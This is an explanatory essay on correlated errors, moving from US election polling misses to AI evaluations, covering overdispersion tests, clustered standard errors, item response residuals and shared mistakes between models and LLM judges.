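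Gelman reported in *Calibration problem in tails of our election forecast* that nearly 10 percent of 150 past state results fell outside the 95 percent intervals of the Economist's model, though a reader who checked the code disputed the calculations. The misses went in both directions, so one national error could not explain them. The team had not noticed the problem because it had been checking swing states and the national result, not the margins in states like Hawaii and Wyoming. In *Some challenges with existing election forecasting methods* (2023), Gelman acknowledged "weird things" in how the model handled correlations between states and wrote that it had been overconfident.

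### The search for a cause

Knowing the size of a shared error does not reveal its cause. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) has looked for causes after each of the last three presidential elections. Its reviews measure error in the margin between the candidates. If a poll overstates one candidate's share of the two-party vote by 2 points, it understates the other's by 2, so its error is 4 points.

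The reviews give both an absolute error, which ignores direction, and a signed error, which keeps it. If half the polls are 2 points too favourable to one side and half to the other, the average absolute error is 2 points and the average signed error is zero. The following figures for national presidential polls come from the latest review, *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, 2025). Positive numbers mean the polls were too favourable to the Democrat.

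| Election | Average signed error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | −0.1 | 2.2 |
| 2012 | −3.0 | 3.1 |
| 2016 | +1.0 | 2.1 |
| 2020 | +3.7 | 4.1 |
| 2024 | +2.5 | 2.6 |

Individual polls were about as accurate in 2024 as in 2008. But the errors in 2008 cancelled out, while almost all the errors in 2024 were in the same direction.

The national polls did well in 2016, but polls in several Midwestern states missed Trump's narrow wins. *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States* (Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2017) reports strong evidence for two causes. First, many voters decided in the last week, and in Wisconsin these voters favoured Trump by nearly 30 points. Second, college graduates were more likely to answer polls and to support Clinton, and many state polls did not correct for this.

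Pollsters call the correction weighting. Suppose graduates make up 60 percent of a poll's respondents but 40 percent of voters, and that 60 percent of graduates and 44 percent of everyone else support Clinton. Her support is 53.6 percent in the raw poll, but 50.4 percent when each group is counted in proportion to its share of voters. Every firm that skips this step makes the same 3-point error, however many people it interviews.

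Andrew Smith, who ran the University of New Hampshire's polls, did not weight by education in 2016, and his results were the worst the centre had ever had. When he added the weights after the election, "everything snapped back to being accurate", he told PolitiFact. This directly tested a suspected cause, because he changed only the weighting and kept the same interviews. But the test covered only one centre's polls, and Smith already knew the result he was trying to match.

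By 2020, most pollsters had adopted the fix of weighting by education. Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues (2021), in *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling*, found that 292 of the 317 late state polls whose weighting they could determine (92 percent) used education weights. Yet the national polls had their largest error in 40 years, and state polls were too favourable to Biden by 4.3 points on average. Missing education weights therefore could not be the main cause in 2020. The diagnosis of 2016 may still be right, because the 2020 error might have been larger without the weights.

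The task force tested other explanations by asking what pattern each would produce. Late deciders favoured Trump by 16 points nationally, but they made up only 5 percent of voters, so they moved the margin by less than a point. If Trump's supporters had been hiding their choice from interviewers, the error should have been smaller in races without him, but it was larger, averaging 6 points in races for senator and governor. The task force also checked respondents against voting records and found that both candidates' supporters had voted at about the same rate, so low turnout among Biden's supporters did not explain the error.

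Part of the error came from people who didn't answer polls, but the task force couldn't establish which people were missing. The polls may have reached too few Republicans. Or they may have reached enough Republicans, but Trump's strongest supporters refused to take part, in which case weighting by party would not help. New voters who responded may also have differed from those who didn't. Each of these would produce the same error, and nobody knows how the people who refused would have answered. The task force also couldn't rule out that several of these causes acted together.

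The 2024 polls were more accurate, though they again underestimated Trump. Pasek and colleagues reweighted the raw answers from more than 50 samples to see how much different corrections helped. Before any weighting, the samples were too favourable to Democrats by 8.6 points on average. Demographic weights reduced this shared error to 5.5 points. Adding respondents' 2020 votes, which were available for most samples, reduced it to 3.4 but did not eliminate it.

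The polls also agreed with each other more closely. In battleground states, their typical spread fell from 3.3 points in 2020 to 2.3 in 2024. Some observers suspected herding, in which firms adjust their results to match earlier polls. A herding firm's results would be closer to polls published the week before its own than to those published the week after. Only one firm showed a significant difference. The task force concluded that firms had come to use similar methods, and warned that this can amplify "shared blind spots".

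Pasek and colleagues traced part of the remaining error to three groups: Republicans in Republican areas, who were underrepresented in the samples; Hispanic voters, whose support for Harris the polls overstated; and people who had not voted in 2020. It is still unclear whether the errors in all three elections share one lasting cause. If the direction of each error were a coin flip, all three would match a quarter of the time. Polls had almost no lean in the 2018 and 2022 midterms, so the cause may be specific to presidential elections or to those with Trump on the ballot.

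### What carries over to AI tests

The formula for the average applies unchanged to AI evaluations, whether the average is over runs, items or whole benchmarks. Five benchmarks may agree because they all use the same flawed grader, just as polls can agree because they use the same weights. Shared error does less harm to comparisons. If polls overstate a candidate's support by 2 points in both September and October, the change they measure between the months is still right. For the same reason, the faulty medical answer keys hardly affected the ranking of the models.

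Comparing signed and absolute errors is harder to apply to AI evaluations. A failure on a pass/fail item has no direction, so failures can't cancel out. The method works for numerical answers, such as cost estimates or stated confidence, where a model can be consistently too high or too low. For other failures, an evaluator has to check whether they occur together, for example with tests for overdispersion.

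Pollsters also learn the true result within weeks. An AI evaluator has an answer key, which may be wrong, and often has nothing like an election result to check predictions of how a model will behave after release. Without an independent measure of the truth, the evaluator can estimate the scatter but not an error that affects every item equally.

Grimmer, Knox and Westwood argue that there are too few elections to show whether probabilistic forecasts are reliable. An AI evaluator can run a test thousands of times, but repeating the same test, like adding polls to one election, does not reveal the shared error. For that, the evaluator has to vary what the runs have in common, such as the grader, the scaffold or the way the items were written. The evaluator can usually change one suspected cause and give the model the same items again, whereas AAPOR's task force could not go back and interview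 the people who had refused to answer in 2020.

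## Testing whether failures occur together more often than chance

Even without an outside result to check against, an evaluator can look for signs of a shared cause by sorting the test items into groups and counting the failures in each. If the failures are independent, the counts differ only by chance, and a simple formula gives how large the differences should be. Differences larger than that mean that failures in the same group tend to occur together.

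### Choosing groups in advance

In a useful group, one fault could affect every item. Items written from one template share its wording, so an ambiguous phrase could spoil all of them. Items based on one source document share its errors, and items that need the same tool fail together when the tool breaks. Topic is a weaker basis for grouping, but it is the label benchmarks most often provide.

The evaluator has to choose the groups before looking at the results. Someone who reads the failures first may notice that many of them mention leap years, group the items accordingly, and get an impressive test result that only repeats what they had noticed. Trying many groupings also makes a false positive more likely. With 20 unrelated groupings and a 5 percent threshold, at least one will look significant 64 percent of the time even if all the failures are independent. An evaluator with four groupings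 can list them all in advance and use a threshold of 1.25 percent for each.

### A worked example

Suppose a test has 1,000 items, 50 from each of 20 templates, and a model fails 100 of them. The failures per template, from fewest to most, are

1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 15, 17

The average is 5 failures per group. If every item had the same 10 percent chance of failing, independently of the others, the counts would follow a binomial distribution with a variance of 50 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 4.5. To get the observed variance, the evaluator squares each count's distance from 5, adds the squares to get 342, and divides by 19, one less than the number of groups. The result is 18, four times the binomial variance. Statisticians call this excess *overdispersion*.

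To check whether chance could explain the result, the evaluator divides 342 by 4.5, which gives a test statistic of 76. If failures were independent, this statistic would approximately follow a chi-squared distribution with 19 degrees of freedom, so it would average 19 and exceed 30.1 only 5 percent of the time. A value of 76 or more would occur less than once in ten million tests.

The approximation is poor when most groups have only one or two failures. The evaluator can then use a *permutation test*, which randomly reassigns the 100 failures among the 1,000 items and recalculates the variance, thousands of times. The share of shuffles with a variance of at least 18 estimates the probability of getting a variance that high by chance.

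The *within-group correlation*, ρ, measures how strongly failures in the same group go together. For groups of m items,

observed variance ÷ binomial variance = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here 4 = 1 + 49ρ, so ρ is about 0.06. Even a value this small means that if one item from a template fails, the chance that another item from the same template also fails is 15.5 percent instead of 10 percent.

The ratio of the two variances, called the design effect, also gives the *effective sample size*, which is the number of independent items that would provide as much information. The full calculation follows.

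| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial variance per group | 50 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Observed variance per group | 342 ÷ 19 | 18 |
| Design effect | 18 ÷ 4.5 | 4 |
| Test statistic | 342 ÷ 4.5 | 76 on 19 degrees of freedom |
| Within-group correlation | (4 − 1) ÷ 49 | 0.06 |
| Effective sample size | 1,000 ÷ 4 | 250 |
| 95% margin, assuming independence | 1.96 × √(0.09 ÷ 1,000) | 1.9 points |
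| 95% margin, corrected | 1.96 × √(0.09 ÷ 250) | 3.7 points |

The evaluator should therefore report a failure rate of 10 percent, plus or minus 3.7 points. The wider margin applies to claims about templates of this kind in general. Someone who cares only about these 20 templates doesn't need to account for chance in which templates were picked.

Writing more items from the same templates would hardly help. Doubling the test to 100 items per template would raise the effective sample size only from 250 to 283, and no number of extra items could raise it above 327 (20 divided by ρ). Keeping the test at 1,000 items but spreading them over 40 templates would raise it to 405.

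### How strong the correlation is in practice

In some benchmarks, most of the items add almost no information. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, generates its questions from symbolic rules, with about 45 questions per rule. Across 30 models, the within-rule correlation was 0.87 to 0.91, so a model that got one question from a rule right usually got the rest right. The design effect was about 40, which reduced the effective sample size to about 130. Accounting for the correlation increased the margin of error on a score of 75 percent from 1.2 points to 7.5.

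Repeated judgments of the same item can be just as redundant. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports on language models that rated each answer ten times. On one dataset, the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings, depending on the model and prompt.

Safety tests often consist of many variants of a few prompts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) notes that these variants succeed and fail together, and recommends that developers publish either the correlation or the effective sample size. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 as a result that can't be corrected for this correlation. The model answered 328 harmful prompts five times each, and four prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The card does not report how many of the 1,640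 responses were harmful. A reader can estimate the share of prompts that can produce such a response (between 0.3 and 3.1 percent), but not the share of responses that were harmful or the correlation between responses.

Kaur also warns that the effective sample size is only an approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each group has its own failure rate drawn from a common distribution. The two methods can give very different results when a test finds no failures. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 1 percent, and the 20 templates have the same within-group correlation of 0.06. If the failures were independent, a test of 1,000 items would find no failures about once in 23,000 attempts. Under the beta-binomial model, this would happen about once in 90 attempts. Treating the test as 250 independent items gives one in 12, which overcorrects for the correlation.

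### Clustered standard errors

The calculation above used equal groups and one correlation for all of them. Social scientists use a more flexible method, *clustered standard errors*, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought to the evaluation of language models. For n items with scores s and an average score s̄, the formula is

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

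where the sum runs over every ordered pair of different items in the same group. If a failure scores 1 and a pass 0, and the average is 0.1, two failures in the same group add 0.81 to the sum, a failure and a pass subtract 0.09, and two passes add 0.01. When failures are scattered at random these contributions roughly cancel. When they are concentrated in a few groups, the sum is large.

For the 20 templates, the formula gives a standard error of 1.85 points, the square root of 342 ÷ 1,000,000. The 95 percent margin is 3.6 points, slightly below the 3.7 calculated earlier, because the formula in effect divides by 20 groups rather than 19. With only five groups, dividing by five rather than four would make the standard error about 11 percent too small.

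Miller applied the method to Anthropic's models on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Groups | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions about one passage | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | Translations of one question | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | Questions about one passage | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

The square of the ratio is the design effect. MGSM consists of 250 school mathematics questions, each in ten languages. Its 2,500 items gave about as much information as 700 independent ones, so the translations added some information, but far less than new questions would have. DROP and RACE-H both have several questions about each passage, yet the correction is large for one and small for the other. An evaluator therefore has to measure the correlation, because it can't be guessed from a benchmark's design.

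Comparisons between two models need a separate calculation. Failures that both models share cancel out when the evaluator subtracts one model's score from the other's on each item, so the evaluator should measure how strongly these differences correlate within groups. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured this for nine pairs of closely ranked models on MMLU-Pro, using its 14 subjects as groups. The median correlation was 0.001, but with about 859 items per subject, even that nearly doubled the variance. For one pair, the design effect was 31.5 because the gap between the two models came mainly from a few subjects. Each of these estimates is uncertain because there are only 14 groups.

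Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of noise, a model's varying answers to the same question and the choice of questions. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, varying answers usually contributed more noise, so averaging over repeated answers makes comparisons much more precise. On the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, comparing models problem by problem and averaging their repeated answers reduced the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Wang calls Miller's correction for groups "impactful" but leaves it out to keep the method simple. Rerunning the same questions doesn't remove the extra uncertainty from having few templates.

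### Finding groups that nobody labelled

Models can fail several items for the same reason even if the items share no template, document or other label. To look for such items, an evaluator can build a table with a row for each item and a column for each model, then search for rows with similar patterns of failure. If the same eight of 18 models fail both a chemistry question and a programming task, the two items may depend on something those models lack.

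The columns can also be successive checkpoints of one model, saved during training. If forty items all begin to fail between the seventh and eighth checkpoints, they may well share a cause, because something changed in that interval. Neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model, though, so ten checkpoints provide much less evidence than ten unrelated models. Comparing when items change from pass to fail is safer than counting every checkpoint as a separate observation.

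In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) built such a table for 18 models and 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks. Saban kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four leading models had failed. A clustering algorithm then grouped these tasks into 25 clusters, mainly by which models failed them, with a small weight for similar wording. About 87 percent of the clusters mixed tasks from different benchmarks, such as general knowledge questions and Python problems.

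Saban measured cluster quality with the silhouette score, which compares each task's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means that tasks are on average no closer to their own cluster than to the next one. The 25 clusters scored a low 0.119, so Saban ran a permutation test to check whether chance could explain it. The test used a rerun with 23 clusters, which scored 0.140. Saban kept the cluster labels fixed, shuffled each model's results across the tasks, and recalculated the score. The average over 1,000 shuffles was −0.085, and none reached 0.140.

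### Why the permutation test proves little

Saban's algorithm chose the labels to fit the real results, and the test then applied those same labels to shuffled results. The labels would fit the real results better even if those results were pure noise, because clustering algorithms also find groups in random data, and shuffling breaks up those groups.

Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, demonstrated the problem by simulating data with no real groups. They clustered each dataset and compared the averages of two clusters with a standard test. The test reported differences far more often than its nominal error rate allowed. *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026) also attributes such errors to the standard reference distribution, which describes groups fixed before anyone saw the data.

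Saban kept the labels fixed because clustering 1,000 shuffled datasets would take up most of the computing budget "without changing the qualitative conclusion". That may be true, but only clustering the shuffled datasets could show it. Far fewer shuffles would have been enough, since 99 can give a p-value as low as 0.01.

Another problem is that the shuffle preserves each model's failure rate but removes all differences in difficulty between tasks. Suppose two models each fail half of 100 tasks, with a 10 percent chance of failing each of the 50 easy tasks and a 90 percent chance of failing each of the 50 hard ones. Among tasks of equal difficulty, the models fail independently. They still fail about 41 tasks in common, compared with 25 after a shuffle. The test would indicate strong dependence even though the hard tasks may be hard for fifty different reasons.

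The shuffle also scatters the gaps in the data. Saban ran six of the models directly and took the results for the other twelve from an old public leaderboard. In all, 55.2 percent of the table was missing, including about 83 percent of the entries for those twelve if the six had complete results. Saban filled each gap with the model's average, so tasks with the same gaps look alike regardless of how the models would have performed on them. The selection of tasks adds another artificial pattern, because if three of the four leading models passed a task in the table, the fourth must have failed it.

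Some of the results look more like a fault in the testing software than a gap in the models' abilities. At least one leading model failed 491 of the 500 basic Python problems in MBPP but only 29 of the 164 in HumanEval, which also consists of short Python problems. GPT-5.4 failed 96 percent of a cluster of questions on business governance, while Llama-3 70B, a much older and weaker model, failed 7 percent. GPT-5.4's results came from Saban's own software and Llama's from the leaderboard. A mistake in how Saban's software read the answers could make the directly tested models fail together, and that shared cause would lie outside the models.

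The better evidence for the clusters comes from Saban's tests on models left out of the clustering. For each model, Saban rebuilt the clusters from the other 17 and predicted which clusters the left-out model would do badly on. Predictions based on the most similar model ranked a cluster it did badly on above one it did well on 88 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for a majority vote of all the models. Since a majority vote already reflects how hard the tasks are in general, the improvement suggests that similar models also fail in similar ways. The testing software could also be the cause, because models that shared it would resemble each other too.

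### Reclustering shuffled data

A fair permutation test has to repeat every step that led to the result, including the clustering. Hanhijärvi, Ojala and colleagues (2009), in *Tell Me Something I Don't Know*, did this while preserving the table's row and column totals. In a table of failures by model and task, each model keeps its number of failures and each task keeps the number of models that failed it, so the shuffle preserves differences in difficulty.

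The procedure repeatedly picks two tasks and two models. If model A failed only the first task and model B failed only the second, it swaps the two failures, so that A fails only the second and B only the first. This leaves each task's and each model's total number of failures unchanged. After many swaps, little remains of the original pattern except these totals. The evaluator then clusters the shuffled table from scratch and records how well the clusters fit. If b of k shuffled tables have clusters that fit at least as well as those in the real table, the p-value is (b + 1) ÷ (k + 1).

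These swaps correspond to the Rasch model, a standard statistical model of tests in which an AI model's chance of passing an item depends only on its ability minus the item's difficulty. As *Spectral Gap for the Binary Fixed-Margin Swap Chain* (2026) explains, every table with the same totals is then equally likely, so a table that stands out from its shuffled versions contains dependence that ability and difficulty don't explain. If a table has missing entries, as Saban's does, the swaps should also leave them where they are.

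Hanhijärvi and colleagues extended the method by making the shuffles preserve more of the patterns in the data. In an example with nine rows and eight columns, the clusters had a p-value of 0.011. The p-value rose to 0.096 when the shuffles also preserved how often two particular pairs of columns coincided, so those two pairs accounted for much of the clustering. After finding one group of related failures, an evaluator can similarly hold that group fixed and test whether the rest still occur together.

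Splitting the data is a simpler alternative, but it works only if the groups in the second half don't depend on the results being tested. Gao and colleagues clustered half of their data, assigned the other half to the same clusters according to its values, and still got far too many false positives. An evaluator can avoid this problem by forming a hypothesis from half the items, such as "the model fails when a question contains a negation", and then sorting the other half by reading only the questions.

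### Removing difficulty first

*Item response models*, which come from educational testing, estimate how difficult each item is and how able each model is. An evaluator can use them to predict every result and then check whether the prediction errors are still correlated. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, fitted a common version to results from more than 3,000 models on five benchmarks:

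P(pass) = c + (1 − c) ÷ (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and c is the chance that a very weak model passes.

Each model's residual on an item is the actual result (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability. Q3 is the correlation between two items' residuals across all the models. If difficulty and ability explain all of the correlation between the two items' results, Q3 should be near zero. A positive value means that models that unexpectedly fail one item tend to unexpectedly fail the other.

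The average Q3 over all pairs of items was between 0.002 and 0.011 on the five benchmarks. After adjusting for this average, Q3 exceeded 0.20 in 0.2 to 2.1 percent of pairs. Li and colleagues conclude that only a small subset of pairs is strongly dependent, probably those that share a template or topic.

These percentages can make a shared cause look less important than it is. A test of 1,000 items has 499,500 pairs. If 40 items share a cause, they form only 780 pairs, or 0.16 percent of the total. If 100 items share one, they form about 1 percent. One cause could therefore affect a tenth of the test even when few pairs are correlated, so the evaluator needs to check whether the correlated pairs connect to form a group.

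The method also needs many models. With 18, as in Saban's table, two unrelated items would show a correlation stronger than 0.47 in either direction about 5 percent of the time. Among 1,253 tasks, about 39,000 pairs would do so by chance. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) points out that errors in estimating ability also leave a positive correlation between residuals even when there is no real dependence. Its remedy is to leave out the two items under test when estimating ability, and to compare the result with data simulated from the fitted model.

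Adjusting for item difficulty can also remove the effect of a shared cause. If 40 items have wrong answer keys and every good model fails them, the item response model fits them as very difficult items, and little correlation remains between the models' failures. The method finds a shared cause only when that cause affects some models more than others of similar ability.

An evaluator who has results for every combination of model, prompt and item can instead estimate how much of the error varies with each. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, did this for 16 models that rated transcripts of mathematics lessons. They defined error as the squared difference between a model's rating and the teacher's measured effect on pupils' learning. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15 percent of the variation in error, and much of the rest was common to all the models. Hardy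 and Kim suggest that the models learned the same biases from similar training data. But every model's error on a lesson is calculated from the same measurement of the teacher's effect, so any mistake in that measurement would also appear as shared error.

### From dependence to causes

Even a sound test establishes only that failures occur together, not what causes them or that there is only one cause. In the worked example, two templates account for 32 of the 100 failures. The test statistic for the other 18 templates is about 20 on 17 degrees of freedom, well within what chance would produce. This suggests looking for a fault in each of the two templates, though dropping the highest counts always makes the rest look more uniform.

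A very different list could produce nearly the same result. If ten templates had one failure each and ten had nine each, the variance would be 16.8 and the test statistic 71. The evaluator would look for something that half the templates have in common. There might also be no common fault. If the groups are topics, one may contain more obscure facts, each of which the model gets wrong for a different reason.

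Counting clusters does not establish how many causes a developer could fix either, because the count depends on how the clustering is done. Saban's algorithm found 25 clusters when it filled missing results with each model's average, 10 when it used zeros, and 13 when it left them missing. The count also ranged from 8 to 25 depending on how much weight the algorithm gave to the wording of the tasks.

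### When a shared cause leaves no trace

A negative result can be just as misleading. Suppose each of the 20 templates contains five items with negative answers, and the model omits every minus sign but makes no other mistakes. Every template then has exactly five failures, and the test statistic is zero, even though one cause explains all 100 failures. Grouping the items by the sign of the answer would reveal that cause, since the model fails all 100 items with negative answers and none of the other 900. The even spread of failures is also a clue, because independent failures would give a statistic below 10.1 only 5 percent of the time.

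A single cause is harder to find when it produces failures at random. If a faulty grader rejects one correct answer in ten, regardless of the question, the number of failures will vary between groups as the binomial formula predicts. The failures are statistically independent, yet fixing the grader would remove them all. No way of grouping the items would reveal the cause, so the evaluator would have to score the same answers again with a different grader.

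## Mistakes that a model and its judge share

Tests for dependence start from a list of recorded failures, and that list may be biased. When one language model grades another's answers, it marks a mistake they share as correct. The errors that models share most widely are therefore the least likely to appear on the list.

Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers. Forty come from a false belief that the judge shares, and the other 60 are unrelated slips. If the judge marks 36 of the 40 and 6 of the 60 as correct, its list of failures will contain 4 from the false belief and 54 slips. An evaluator reading that list would see almost no systematic error, although one false belief caused 40 percent of the wrong answers.

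In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how shared mistakes affect scores by using one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for grading other models. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked the errors they shared as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed.

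### False agreement

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same mistake. Both models judge the same claims, and *false agreement* is the share of false claims that both accept as true. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

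The first term is how often both would be wrong if their errors were independent. The second is the extra overlap from correlation. The error rates also limit how large or small the overlap can be:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ false agreement ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

Two models can't share more errors than the more accurate one makes. If their error rates add up to more than 100 percent, some of their errors must overlap. For example, if one model accepts 60 percent of false claims and another accepts 70 percent of the same claims, their errors must overlap on at least 30 percent of them.

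The table shows this calculation for error rates of 10 and 5 percent, with the first model under test and the second as its judge.

| Correlation between errors | False agreement | Share of the model's failures that the judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 25% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible) | 5% | 50% |

The judge's error rate is 5 percent in every row, so an evaluator can't tell from that rate alone whether the list is missing 5 percent of the failures or half of them.

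### Asking about a claim and its opposite

Calculating false agreement requires knowing which claims are false, but Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that doesn't require this. An evaluator gives each model a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. The evaluator can then count how often two models make this mistake on the same pair of claims.

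In the paper's example, two models judge 100 pairs, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true claim. False agreement is 10 percent, and the check proves it is at least 6 percent.

In the other four pairs, the models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Their answers don't contradict each other, so they look exactly like correct answers. The models' recorded answers would be the same if the other claim in each pair were the true one, so analyzing the answers alone can't reveal these errors.

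The check is therefore better at finding confusion than at finding a definite false belief. Two pupils who always subtract the smaller digit from the larger would both accept "52 − 37 is 25" and reject "52 − 37 is not 25", so they would pass the check even though they make the same mistake.

The check catches more false agreement when models lean towards "yes", as many do, because they then accept both a claim and its opposite. After correcting for this, Gorbett and colleagues found that the check caught between 30 and 78 percent of false agreement, depending on the dataset. An evaluator also has to write true opposites, because two models can accept both claims in a badly written pair without making a mistake.

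### Choosing a judge from a different family

A common precaution is to choose a judge from a different company or model family. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models judged claims from five datasets, which covered simple facts, common misconceptions, reading comprehension, inference and film reviews. The researchers trained two kinds of probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true.

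| Type of probe | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but hardly changed false agreement. One reason is that two families had only one model each, so those models could appear only in mixed pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Without them, false agreement with logistic probes was 8.4 percent for both same-family and mixed pairs.

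Another reason, which follows from the formula, is that correlation produces only part of the overlap. Suppose two models each accept 20 percent of false claims. Lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15 percent reduces that share to 6.8 percent.

Individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so measuring a particular pair is much more informative than knowing the models' families. The study used fixed claims, though, and the researchers note that errors may correlate more when a judge grades another model's answers.

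### Accurate models agree more when they are wrong

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four answer options per question, they did so 60 percent of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options, the models agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 12.7 percent for random choices.

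More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even after the researchers controlled for company and, where known, size and architecture. The researchers suggest that models may be converging as they improve, but the data don't establish why. They also note that some wrong answers are closer to being right, and better models may be more likely to choose them. Weak models often guess, which scatters their errors across the options. As models improve, they guess less, so a larger share of their errors comes from questions with a tempting wrong answer.

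Wrong answer keys would have the same effect. Suppose 3 percent of the keys are wrong and a model answers all of those questions correctly. Those questions would make up 7.5 percent of the model's apparent errors if it scores 60 percent, but 30 percent if it scores 90 percent. Two strong models would then often be counted as agreeing on a wrong answer when both had given the right one. Both leaderboards drew their questions from MMLU or its successor, and MMLU is known to contain wrong keys.

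Estimation questions give more detail than multiple-choice ones because each error has a size and a direction. For *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities. The models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. After the researchers removed this tendency, different models' errors on the same questions were still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69.

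Fortuna and Bertalanič then checked how much of this came from the answer key. They flagged 29 of the 529 questions because the different models' estimates were close to each other but differed from the key by a factor of about 30 or more. They could independently check the answers to only four of these, and the models were right on all four. Most of the others were badly posed. Removing all 29 reduced the typical shared error by only 5.3 percent, so wrong keys were not the main cause. The method can miss a wrong key if the models disagree, and it can also remove questions on which they share a real mistake.

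After three rounds of debate, disagreement within teams of five copies of the same model had fallen by 93 percent, but the error common to their answers was almost unchanged.

### How many independent votes a panel has

Some evaluators use several judges and take a majority vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 items, the answer key was the majority view of 100 people.

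The formula for effective sample size also works for judges. With k judges and an average correlation of ρ between their errors,

effective number of judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ 4.13, or 2.18, independent votes. At that correlation, adding judges could not raise that number above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member alone.

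Unanimity was also much weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seemed. The judges all gave the same answer on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1 percent of them. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02 percent.

The effective number of judges uses only the correlations between pairs, so it can understate how often all the judges fail together. If three judges are each wrong half the time and no two have correlated errors, all three can still be wrong together on anywhere from 0 to 25 percent of items. In Chen (2026), *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, attempted 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed the same 17 problems, about 2.5 times as many as a statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted. A program graded the answers, so mistakes that a judge shared with the models can't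 explain the result. The size of the excess is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems.

### Why models give the same wrong answer

Models may agree on a wrong answer because they learned it from the same text, but ambiguous questions, incorrect answer keys and tempting wrong options can produce the same pattern. If the shared text is the cause, a developer may need to change the training data; otherwise, the evaluator needs to change the test.

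An evaluator can test whether ambiguous items explain the shared mistakes by keeping only the items on which people agree. Kohli did this with 179 items on which at least 80 percent of the annotators gave the same answer. The nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes, so ambiguity could not fully explain their shared mistakes.

Some of the correlation arises because some items divide people more than others. Kohli also simulated human panels by drawing ten labels at random from the annotators' answers to each item. The draws were independent by design, but because of this variation between items, the ten labels were equivalent to only 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes across three datasets.

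Judges and people may also apply different standards. In Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, three language models graded the same answers as Jev, a model that returns only a probability for each permitted verdict. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same verdict 96.0 percent of the time, compared with the 50.3 percent expected if their errors were independent. On six of the seven datasets with graded scales, all four judges gave lower scores on average than the human raters. The raters had worked from each benchmark's own instructions, while the judges read the researchers' versions. Some of the apparent shared error may therefore be a difference in scoring conventions. Having people rate a sample with the judges' instructions would test this.

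Someone who has not seen the models' answers can look for errors in the answer key by checking the disputed items against an independent source. This method is limited when few answers can be checked, as Fortuna and Bertalanič's audit shows.

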